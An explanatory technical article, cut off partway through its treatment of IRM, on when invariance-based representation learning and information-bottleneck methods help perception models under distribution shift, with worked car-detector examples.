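# When invariance-based representation learning holds under distribution shift in perception

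## What is distribution shift, and what is an invariant representation?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later used on. It occurs constantly in machine perception, where models locate and name things in camera images and other sensor data, because weather, daylight, streets and cameras all alter the images. Accuracy usually falls as a result. Invariance-based representation learning is one family of remedies. It trains a model to compute a representation of each image, an internal code that keeps what the task needs and stays the same, in some respect, when conditions change. Researchers have meant at least three different things by "the same", and what one can expect of a method depends on which of these it is designed to achieve.

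A car detector trained only on clear days may later have to work in fog, at night and, after a hardware change, with another camera. *CD-FKD* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, trained on 19,395 clear-day street images. *GIFT* (2026) reports newer scores on the same benchmark for a detector built on DINOv2, a large vision model pre-trained extensively on other images. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), averaged over seven classes of vehicles and people. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false detections.

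| Test condition | Faster R-CNN | Newer detector with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day (as in training) | 54.9 | 76.0 |
| Clear night | 36.6 | 63.3 |
| Rain at dusk | 27.9 | 65.9 |
| Fog by day | 32.1 | 58.3 |
| Rain at night | 12.1 | 49.9 |

The newer detector does better in fog than the older one does on clear days, but it still does almost 18 points worse in fog than on clear days. Weather and light may not account for the whole drop, because the five test sets show different scenes. The table doesn't include a change of camera, which can alter colours, noise and field of view even when the road and weather stay the same.

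### The parts of the model and the data

A real detector outputs many boxes per image, but the definitions are easier to state for a single crop. The input X is the crop, and the label Y is "car" or "no car". An encoder computes a representation Z, a list of numbers, from X, and a classifier predicts Y from Z. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the predictor as $f = w \circ \phi$, where $\phi$ is the encoder and $w$ is the classifier.

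An environment, often called a "domain", is a set of data collected under one condition, such as clear days in one city or night drives with one camera. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the labelled examples from all environments and adjusts the encoder and classifier to minimise the average error.

That recipe rewards any regularity that lowers the average, including ones that will not last. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can get a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two environments, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. The difference in percentages is evidence that the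 background is unreliable, and shuffling the two sets together discards that evidence. The animal's shape is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label varies. For the car detector, the crisp shadow under a car on a sunny day would be a plausible shortcut.

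### Covariate, concept and label shift

A model learns from the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y). This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input, or as P(Y)P(X|Y), the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs with that label. Each standard type of shift holds one of these factors fixed.

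Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose most of the training drives took place around noon, but the model is mostly used in the late afternoon. Low sun, which was rare in training, becomes common, but an image crop that showed a car in training would still show a car.

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same image crop can need a different label. A small grey smudge far down the road is almost never a car on a clear day, since a car at that distance would look sharp, but in fog it may well be one. Concept shift also occurs when labelling rules change, for instance when annotators in a new country count pick-up trucks as cars.

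Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). If the detector moves from city streets to country roads, fewer crops contain cars, but the cars look the same.

Fog does not fit neatly into any of these. It changes how cars look, which rules out pure label shift, and it produces images that never occurred on clear days. Covariate shift is much less harmful when there is support overlap, meaning every feature value met in use also occurred in training. Without overlap, the training data contain no evidence about what the new images mean. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which adapting to a new environment is impossible without overlap or some further assumption.

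### Measuring what a representation keeps

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an outcome with probability $p$ and its opposite,

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If half of all crops contain a car, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. If one crop in ten contains a car, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no car" is usually right.

Mutual information, $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$, is how much that uncertainty drops when one knows another variable $Z$. In the earlier example, half the crops contain cars. If a two-valued feature matches the correct label 90% of the time, whichever value it has, knowing it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits about the label. If the match rate falls to 70% in fog, the feature carries 0.12 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

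A representation computed from an image cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. Based on this limit, *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation $Z$ of an input $X$ as sufficient for the label $Y$ if it keeps all the information $X$ contains about $Y$, so that $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. A sufficient representation is minimal if it carries the least information about the input among all sufficient representations.

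Suppose image crops show either a car or an empty road, in either clear air or light fog. All four combinations are equally common, and the image always reveals which one it shows. Recording the combination takes 2 bits, which is sufficient for telling whether there is a car but not minimal. A code that records only "car" or "no car" takes 1 bit and is both sufficient and minimal. A code that records only the weather also takes 1 bit but is useless for this task. Achille and Soatto call the weather a nuisance because it affects the image but carries no information about the label. The information bottleneck is a training objective that tries to reach the 1-bit car code by penalising information about the input while rewarding information about the label.

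Weather is a nuisance here only because cars are equally frequent in both weathers. If foggy roads have fewer cars, fog is evidence about the label, and a sufficient representation has to keep information about fog for a blurred crop that may or may not show a car. Whether a representation is sufficient or minimal also depends on the distribution. For example, a code for the shadow under a car might be sufficient on sunny days but carry no information about the label at night.

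Mutual information can describe the shift as well. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, introduce a variable $t$ that records whether an example belongs to the training data or the test data. The total shift is the information that $t$ carries about input and label together, and it splits exactly:

$$I(X,Y;t) = I(X;t) + I(Y;t|X).$$

The term $I(X;t)$ measures covariate shift, or how well one could tell training images from test images without looking at labels. The term $I(Y;t|X)$ measures concept shift, or how much the label probabilities for the same image differ between training and test.

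### Three properties called invariance

A representation Z has **matched features** when its distribution is the same in every environment $e$, so that P(Z|e) = P(Z). Seeing the values of Z would not help you guess whether they came from a clear day or from fog. The definition does not involve labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses "invariant representation" in this sense.

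**A stable label rule.** The label probabilities given the representation are the same in every environment, P(Y|Z,e) = P(Y|Z). Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, define an invariant feature this way. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, aims at a close relative, a representation on which one classifier is optimal in all training environments at once. For the usual loss functions that amounts to equal average labels at every feature value that the environments share. A value that occurs only in fog imposes no constraint at all. (Federici and colleagues call the stable label rule "sufficiency", which is easy to confuse with a sufficient representation.)

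**Insensitivity to a transformation.** The representation stays the same when the input is transformed, so $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in a set that the system's designer chooses, such as small shifts, rotations or changes of brightness. This is a property of the encoder $f$ alone, and its definition doesn't involve environments or labels.

Matched features do not guarantee a stable label rule. Suppose the encoder records only whether the object in the middle of each crop is darker or brighter than the road around it. By day most cars look darker than sunlit asphalt, and at night their lights make them brighter. The counts below are invented.

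| Environment | Feature Z | Crops | With a car | Without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | darker than the road | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Clear day | brighter than the road | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Night | darker than the road | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Night | brighter than the road | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Each environment has 50 dark and 50 bright crops, so the feature distributions match, but the relation between brightness and label is reversed. A classifier that answers "car" for dark crops errs on 10% of crops by day and 90% at night. The opposite classifier errs on 90% by day and 10% at night, and a constant answer errs on half the crops in both. For any classifier that uses only Z, the two error rates add up to 100%. Z carries 0.53 bits of information about the label within each environment, so a high information score on clear days would not have revealed the problem.

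Zhao and colleagues prove the same point with an example on the number line. A simple rule on the original inputs classifies both environments without error, and errors appear only when the encoder makes the two sets of inputs coincide. The night-time crops behave similarly. The whole image shows whether it is night, and a rule that used this fact would have a 10% error rate in both conditions, but matching the features removed that information.

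Matching features also causes errors when the label frequencies differ between environments. Suppose half the crops contain cars by day and a fifth do at night. A classifier that is perfect by day labels half the day's crops "car". If the feature distributions match, it also labels half the night's crops "car", so at least 30 in 100 are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states more generally that, with matched features and no error in training, the error in the new environment has a lower bound that grows with the difference in label frequencies.

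Conversely, a label rule can remain stable while the distribution of a feature changes. Suppose 50 of 100 crops show wheels by day, 45 of them with a car, and 20 of 100 show wheels on a quiet night, 18 of them with a car. In both conditions, a tenth of the crops without wheels contain cars. Predicting a car whenever wheels are visible is wrong on 10% of crops both by day and by night. A method that requires matched feature distributions would discard this feature. Arjovsky and colleagues object to feature matching because the distribution of a good causal feature may change from place to place.

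Insensitivity can lead to the other two under ideal conditions. If fog were exactly one of the transformations that the encoder ignores, and the same scenes occurred in both weathers, then each foggy crop would get the same code as its clear twin, and both matched features and a stable label rule would follow. Real fog only roughly resembles the fog that a designer can simulate, and no guarantee covers the difference. The choice of transformations can also do harm. For example, an encoder that ignores colour cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one by its hue. An encoder that maps every image to the same code has matched features and ignores every transformation, but it is useless because the code contains no information about the image.

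### Generalisation and adaptation

How much of this a developer can check depends on the available data. In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled data from the training environments and unlabelled data from the target condition. For example, a carmaker might have a month of unannotated recordings of driving in fog. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the target condition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard domain generalisation as the best approximation to real prediction problems, where nobody foresaw the change.

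Unlabelled foggy images are enough to test whether features match across environments, but testing whether the rule linking features to labels is stable requires labels. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example with two candidate features. Both predict the label perfectly in the training environment and match the target's distribution, but only one works on the target, and the unlabelled data can't show which. In a variant of the example, the bad feature is stuck in the target at a single value that never occurred in training. It no longer matches, so feature matching picks the good one. Matching can therefore help when the shortcut's failure is detectable without labels.

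In domain generalisation, even that test is unavailable for the target. With several training environments, one can check whether the features match and the label rule is stable, but only across those environments. The clear-day detector has a single training environment, so there is nothing to compare, and every representation meets both conditions trivially. Its designer can only make the representation insensitive to chosen transformations or rely on whatever a pre-trained encoder has learned from other data.

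Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that one has to assume some regularity links the training environments to the unseen one, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. The assumption depends on how wide a range of conditions the detector has to cover. Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate both extremes with an animal classifier. If every photograph, in training and in use, shows the animal in its natural habitat, the background is useful evidence and discarding it lowers accuracy. If the range includes total darkness, pictures taken in it are black, so the animal's appearance no longer has a stable relation to the label and no reasonable solution exists. Fog, night and a new camera fall between these extremes. When such a condition is missing from the training environments, it is an open question which of the three properties, once established on those environments, will still hold.

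## How does an information bottleneck decide what to discard?

An information bottleneck penalizes the information a representation keeps about the image and does not directly target any of the three kinds of invariance. The penalty requires no comparison between environments, so a developer could apply it even to the clear-day detector.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed the idea as a theory of compression. Anyone who compresses a recording of speech has to settle which details matter. They let a second variable settle it: the transcript if the goal is speech recognition, or the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise the speaker. In perception that variable is the label Y. In the notation most common in deep learning, the encoder should maximise

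$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X).$$

Here β works like a price. At β = 0.1, an extra bit about the image is worth keeping only if it brings more than 0.1 bits about the label. Take the earlier crops in which cars and fog occur independently. The code that records both scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the code that records only the car scores 0.9, and the code that records only the weather scores −0.1. The car code wins at every β between 0 and 1. Above 1, a constant code with a score of 0 wins, because no code can hold more information about the label than about the image. (Tishby and colleagues put β on the label term instead, so a large β in their paper means little compression.)

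They also derived the form of the best encoder for a known data distribution. In the notation used here it is

$$p(z|x)\;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,D_{KL}\big[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|z)\big]\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The image x affects the right-hand side only through its label probabilities p(y|x), so two crops with the same label probabilities get the same codes, however different they look. As β rises, crops with merely similar label probabilities also become harder to tell apart.

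The information bottleneck formula uses probabilities from the training distribution. Suppose a car's shape makes one image crop 90% likely to show a car, and a crisp shadow makes another crop 90% likely to show one. The formula treats the two crops as interchangeable, although only one of the two clues may still be visible in fog.

### A version that a network can train on

Nobody knows p(y|x) for street images, and the two information terms involve averages that a network cannot compute exactly. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each term with a bound that the network can compute.

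An information bottleneck starts with a noisy encoder. For each number in the code, the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), then draws $z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. If the means for two crops differ by much less than the spread, their codes are nearly indistinguishable. Because ε doesn't depend on μ or σ, training can still adjust both by gradient descent.

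The label term equals $H(Y)-H(Y|Z)$, and $H(Y|Z)$ depends on the unknown true probabilities p(y|z). A classifier q(y|z) takes their place. An imperfect classifier can only make the average of −log q(y|z) larger than $H(Y|Z)$, so

$$I(Z;Y)\;\geq\; H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big].$$

H(Y) is a constant, which leaves the usual prediction loss to minimise.

Computing the compression term exactly would require p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible images. Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, for which they choose a standard Gaussian. This can only overstate the cost:

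$$I(Z;X)\;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big].$$

Putting the bounds together gives the loss for N training examples:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log q(y_n|z_n)\big]+\beta\, D_{KL}\big[p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big).$$

For a single Gaussian number in the code, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises it to 2.9 bits, and also shrinking the spread to 0.1 raises it to 5.5 bits. The network discards information by giving a number μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which makes that number pure noise.

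On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got a test error of 1.13% at β = 0.001, against 1.38% for a comparable network without the bottleneck. Above roughly β = 0.01 the error rose sharply, because the code then held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to distinguish ten classes. The best results came when the bound on I(Z;X) was between 10 and 100 bits. The true value may be lower, but a code in that range can probably hold much more than the digit's label.

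The loss applies the same β to every part of the code. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint motivated by materials science, argues that this suppresses weak but useful features along with noise, since both appear as small variations.

### The conditional form and the variance proxy

The penalty on I(Z;X) partly works against the prediction term. Since Z depends on the label only through the image,

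$$I(X;Z)=I(X;Z|Y)+I(Z;Y).$$

$I(Z;Y)$ is the information about the label that the task needs. $I(X;Z|Y)$ is the information the code carries about the image that the label doesn't provide, such as a car's colour. Ian Fischer's Conditional Entropy Bottleneck penalises only this second term. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) gives his objective as minimising $I(X;Z|Y)-\gamma I(Z;Y)$. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that the conditional penalty can fall to zero while the code keeps its label information, which is impossible for $I(X;Z)$.

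In exact form, though, the change is smaller than it looks. Substituting the identity into the original objective gives

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta I(X;Z)=(1-\beta)\Big[I(Z;Y)-\tfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,I(X;Z|Y)\Big].$$

For any β between 0 and 1, the original and conditional objectives rank all codes identically once the weight is adjusted. A β of 0.1 in the original corresponds to a weight of 1/9 in the conditional form, or γ = 9.

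The trainable versions do differ. The conditional bound compares each code with a reference distribution for its own class, q(z|y), so the penalty no longer pulls cars and empty roads towards the same point. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, centre each reference distribution on a fixed text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a car". The embedding comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They justify the conditional form by noting that cues specific to an environment can predict the label in training, so penalising I(Z;X) does not separate them from real content. By the identity above, the exact conditional penalty doesn't separate them either. If their method does separate them, it is probably because the text embeddings bring in knowledge from outside the training images.

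A cheaper penalty does without a noisy encoder. When an encoder is deterministic and its codes are discrete, I(Z;X) equals the entropy H(Z), which *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) uses as the cost in general. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, go a step further and penalise only the variance of the model's output. Among continuous variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so

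$$h(Z)\leq \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\big),$$

where h is the entropy of a continuous variable. Lowering the variance lowers this ceiling. It does not necessarily remove information. Halving every output of a noiseless network divides the variance by four and leaves the content untouched. The proxy measures compression only relative to some fixed level of noise, and Ahuja and colleagues do add a small noise term in their theory.

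### Two examples in bits

Ahuja and colleagues use two toy problems to show when compression finds the stable feature and when it doesn't. In one, a stable bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines the label, while a shortcut bit agrees with it 90% of the time. In the car detector example, the stable bit could stand for the car's shape and the shortcut bit for its crisp shadow.

| Code | Cost (bits) | Label information (bits) | Score at β = 0.1 |
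|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.47 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Shadow only | 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Once the shape is known, storing the shadow takes another 0.47 bits, its remaining uncertainty, and adds no information about the label, so compression drops it at every β between 0 and 1. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, calls such a factor redundant, to distinguish it from a nuisance such as the weather in the earlier crops.

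Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using the shadow bit. A classifier could add the shape bit to half the shadow bit and output "car" when the sum is above 0.75. It would classify every combination of the two bits correctly in training. But if a new condition produces a shadow value of 2, which never occurred in training, an empty road scores 1 and is misclassified as a car.

In the other problem, the label is the XOR of two stable bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, except that noise flips some labels. In the earlier brightness example, a crop probably contains a car if it is day or if the object is brighter than the road, but not both. A shortcut bit copies the label after the noise is added, with fewer errors than the XOR has. Ahuja and colleagues do not specify the rates. Suppose that noise flips 25% of the labels, and that the shortcut is wrong 5% of the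 time in one environment and 15% in another, or 10% in the pooled data.

| Code | Cost (bits) | Label information (bits) | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable bits | 2 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Their XOR | 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| XOR and shortcut | 1.88 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The bottleneck keeps the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the two stable bits having a higher entropy than the shortcut. But a deep network can compute the XOR of those bits inside the encoder and store only the result, which takes 1 bit, the same as the shortcut. The bottleneck would still keep the shortcut, because it predicts the label better. Ordinary training would favor the shortcut too, so compression doesn't cause the mistake, though it fails to correct it. If the shortcut were wrong more than 25% of the time, the bottleneck would keep the 1-bit XOR instead. With β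 below about 0.08, the best code in the table keeps both, but the most accurate classifier still follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree.

The same loophole weakens the shadow example. The classifier that added half the shadow bit gives the same answer as the shape bit on every training crop. If the encoder does that calculation itself and outputs only the answer, its code uses 1 bit and carries 1 bit of label information, just like the shape code. The bottleneck objective therefore scores the two codes equally, but only the shape code works when the shadow takes the value 2. Compression favors the stable feature here only if the penalty applies before the network reduces its features to a decision. Ahuja and colleagues do this in their linear models by penalizing the weighted sum before thresholding.

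### Stability does not enter the objective

Both information terms are functions of the pooled training distribution, so the bottleneck responds only to how many bits a feature takes to encode and how much those bits help predict the training labels. If the names in the shadow example were swapped, the bit that fixes the label in training would be an accident of data collection, and the bit that agrees with the label 90% of the time would keep that rate everywhere. The numbers in the table would not change, so the bottleneck would make the same choice, even though it would now be the wrong one.

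In the XOR example, as with the cows on pasture, pooling the data hides differences in the shortcut's error rate between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an invariance constraint to the bottleneck and prove guarantees for the combination under specific assumptions.

Discarding redundant features also carries a risk. On a clear day, tail lights may add no information beyond the car's shape, so a compressed code would drop them. In fog, the shape blurs and the lights may be the best clue left. Ning and colleagues cite a similar argument by Xie and Li (2024) that features which look redundant can be crucial under distribution shift.

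### Limits of measuring compression

Mutual information can fail even as a penalty on what an encoder keeps. A single real number has unlimited decimal places, so a noiseless encoder can in principle store an entire image in one. With such an encoder and continuous inputs, I(Z;X) is often infinite. Kawaguchi and colleagues give deterministic networks with sigmoid activations as an example, but they also show that I(Z;X) can be finite for some input distributions in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero.

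Finite numerical precision and a finite training set keep I(Z;X) finite, but they can also make it uninformative. If the encoder gives each of the 19,395 clear-day images a different code, I(Z;X) over those images is log₂ 19,395 ≈ 14.2 bits, whether the codes group the cars or scatter them at random.

Researchers usually get around this by adding noise or sorting the values into bins, but the result then depends on the amount of noise or the width of the bins. Wide bins make almost any code look compressed. Kawaguchi and colleagues add a term to their error bound for how much the binning can change the model's loss, so widening the bins doesn't automatically improve the bound. Alemi and colleagues avoid the problem by using a noisy encoder, whose noise is part of the model and actually destroys information.

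A different difficulty arises when the image determines the label completely. This holds in most training sets, where each image occurs once and has one label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that β then stops working as a dial. Because I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y),

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta I(Z;X)\;\leq\;(1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y)\;\leq\;(1-\beta)\,H(Y).$$

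When the input fully determines the label, a code that copies the label maximises the bottleneck objective for every β between 0 and 1. A developer who varies β to adjust the strength of compression should therefore, in theory, get the same code each time. On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues found three outcomes: no compression at β = 0, one tight cluster per digit for small positive values, and a collapse of all digits together from about β = 0.45. The theory puts the collapse at β = 1, and they attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation. Approximately the same problem occurs when the labels are slightly noisy.

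Squaring the information term, so that the objective becomes $I(Z;Y)-\beta I(Z;X)^2$, penalizes each additional bit more than the last and lets β control the amount of compression again. The network then formed ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2 and three at 0.5, but the groups made little sense. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own and the other eight shared the third, while other runs grouped the digits differently. A code can be optimal by the bottleneck's criterion without being a sensible summary of the image. In theory, one that copies the label half the time at random and otherwise outputs a constant is also optimal for its size.

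An information bottleneck is also easy to achieve through label smoothing, a common training method that replaces a target of 100% certainty with, for example, 90% and spreads the rest over all classes. Kudo proves that, for a sufficiently flexible model and data without conflicting labels, label smoothing can reach optimal bottleneck solutions at every level of compression of interest, with the model's output as the compressed representation. Many image classifiers have therefore already been trained with a form of bottleneck.

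### What the error bound covers

Compression does have a proven benefit, which concerns overfitting. For an encoder φ trained on a random set S of n examples, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, has the form

$$\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|Y)+I(\phi;S)+1}{n}}.$$

The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. The term I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. The bound needs this term because an encoder could memorise the training labels and still output a tiny code. The two terms can move in opposite directions. In deeper layers of the networks measured, the code held less information about the image, but the encoder up to that layer depended more on the training data.

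They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and compared estimates of these quantities with the actual gap in loss. When they took the smallest value over the layers, the sum of both terms had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap, against 0.71 for I(X;Z|Y) alone. The rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.86 for the sum and 0.85 for I(X;Z|Y) averaged over the layers. They present compression as one way to control this gap, but not a necessary one.

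The expected loss in the bound is the loss on new data from the same distribution as the training set. For the clear-day detector, that means more clear days from the same streets and cameras, so the theorem doesn't cover fog. In the XOR example, I(X;Z|Y) is 0.47 bits for the shortcut code and 0.81 bits for the stable one, so this part of the bound is better for the shortcut. If the shortcut's relation to the label then reversed in a new environment, the error rate of a classifier that relied on it would rise from 10% to 90%, while that of a classifier using the XOR would stay at 25%.

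## How do methods use several environments to find stable features?

Some methods keep the training environments apart instead of pooling them. They record which environment E each image came from, and add a penalty for some kind of dependence on E:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}.$$

Federici and colleagues group the best-known methods by the quantity their penalty pushes towards zero. Independence, I(E;Z) = 0, is the matched-features property. In a detector trained on day and night crops, it means that the code contains no information about whether a crop was taken by day or at night. Sufficiency, I(Y;E|Z) = 0, is the stable label rule, which means that crops with a given code have the same chance of showing a car by day and at night. Separation, I(E;Z|Y) = 0, requires independence within each label, so crops of cars must have the same mix of codes by day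 and at night, and so must crops of empty road.

The table shows three invented features, each computed from 100 crops per condition. The first two come from earlier examples. For the third, the only difference at night is that 20 crops contain cars instead of 50.

| Feature (day / night) | Crops that show it | Cars among those crops | Cars that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object darker than the road | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
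| Wheels, on a quiet night | 50% / 20% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 69% |
| Wheels, with only the car frequency changed | 50% / 26% | 90% / 69% | 90% / 90% |

Darkness satisfies only independence, the wheels on a quiet night satisfy only sufficiency, and the wheels in the last row satisfy only separation. Yet in both wheel examples, predicting a car whenever wheels are visible is wrong on 10% of crops in each condition. A good feature can therefore fail two of the three criteria, and which two it fails depends on how the data arose.

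The criteria are linked by an identity:

$$I(E;Z|Y)+I(E;Y)=I(Y;E|Z)+I(E;Z).$$

If cars are equally frequent in every environment, I(E;Y) is zero and separation is equivalent to independence and sufficiency together. If their frequency differs, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. A developer can check whether it differs by counting the labels in each environment.

Under separation, the detector's confidence is wrong when the frequency of cars changes, but Bayes' rule can correct it. In the last row, the odds that a crop with wheels contains a car are 9 to 1 by day. The prior odds of a car at night are a quarter of what they are by day, so the corrected odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The correction requires an estimate of how common cars are at night.

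### Independence: DANN and CORAL

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second classifier to the encoder, which predicts the environment from the code. Their method is known as DANN. The label classifier and the encoder minimise

$$L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{env}},$$

while the environment classifier minimises its own loss, $L_{\text{env}}$.

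In a training step, the network encodes a batch of day and night crops and computes both losses. Each classifier takes an ordinary gradient step. The encoder's parameters θ, with step size η, change by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{env}}}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

The second minus sign moves the encoder towards codes on which the environment classifier does worse. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements this sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the environment classifier. The layer leaves codes unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so standard training software can update all parts in one step.

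With equally many day and night crops, the best possible environment classifier has a loss of 1 − I(E;Z) bits, where I(E;Z) is the mutual information between the environment E and the code Z. Raising that loss to 1 bit therefore makes the code independent of the environment. The classifier used must be close to the best possible, because a poor one can have a loss of 1 bit even when the code still contains information about whether it is night.

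Ganin and colleagues justify DANN with a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from terms for the sample size, the bound on the error in a new environment is the sum of the training error, a distance between the two sets of codes, and a term β. One can estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of an environment classifier, so it is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance. β is at least the smallest total error that a single classifier can achieve over both environments. For the darkness feature, the distance is 0, but any classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 100%, so β is at least 100% and the bound rules out no error rate. DANN's loss contains no term that keeps β small.

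CORAL matches a summary of the codes and needs no second classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices of the codes, which record how much each of the d numbers varies and how they vary together:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_{\text{day}}-C_{\text{night}}\rVert_F^2.$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries. Suppose the code is a single number with variance 4 by day and 1 at night, so the penalty is (4 − 1)²/4 = 9/4. If one of n day crops has a code δ above the day average, the gradient of the penalty with respect to that code is 3δ/(n − 1). A training step on the penalty moves that code towards the day average and moves night codes away from the night average. This continues until the two variances match or the label loss prevents further change.

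Matching covariances does not make the codes independent of the environment. If every night code were 10 higher than its day counterpart, the penalty would be zero, but a threshold would still identify the night crops. A constant code would also make the penalty zero, so the label loss has to stay in the objective, as Sun and Saenko note. On a benchmark with 31 kinds of office objects in three image collections, CORAL raised average accuracy over six transfers between collections from 70.1% to 72.1%.

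Both methods began in domain adaptation. Researchers also use them to match representations across labelled training environments, hoping that the representations will also match in an unseen environment.

### Sufficiency: IRM and REx

If R^e is the average loss, or risk, in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises the average of the R^e under the condition

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

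Checking this condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a practical version, IRMv1. They treat the network's output as final, multiply it by a dummy number w = 1, and penalise the slope of each environment's risk with respect to w:

$$J=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

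A slope of zero means that slightly scaling the outputs up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment.

Suppose the label is +1 for a car and −1 for an empty road, and the risk is the average squared error. A shape feature matches the label on 75% of image crops both by day and at night. A brightness feature matches it on 90% by day and 80% at night. The table shows each feature multiplied by the constant that gives the lowest risk on the pooled data.

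| Feature | Risk by day | Risk at night | Slope by day | Slope at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, outputs ±0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, outputs ±0.7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

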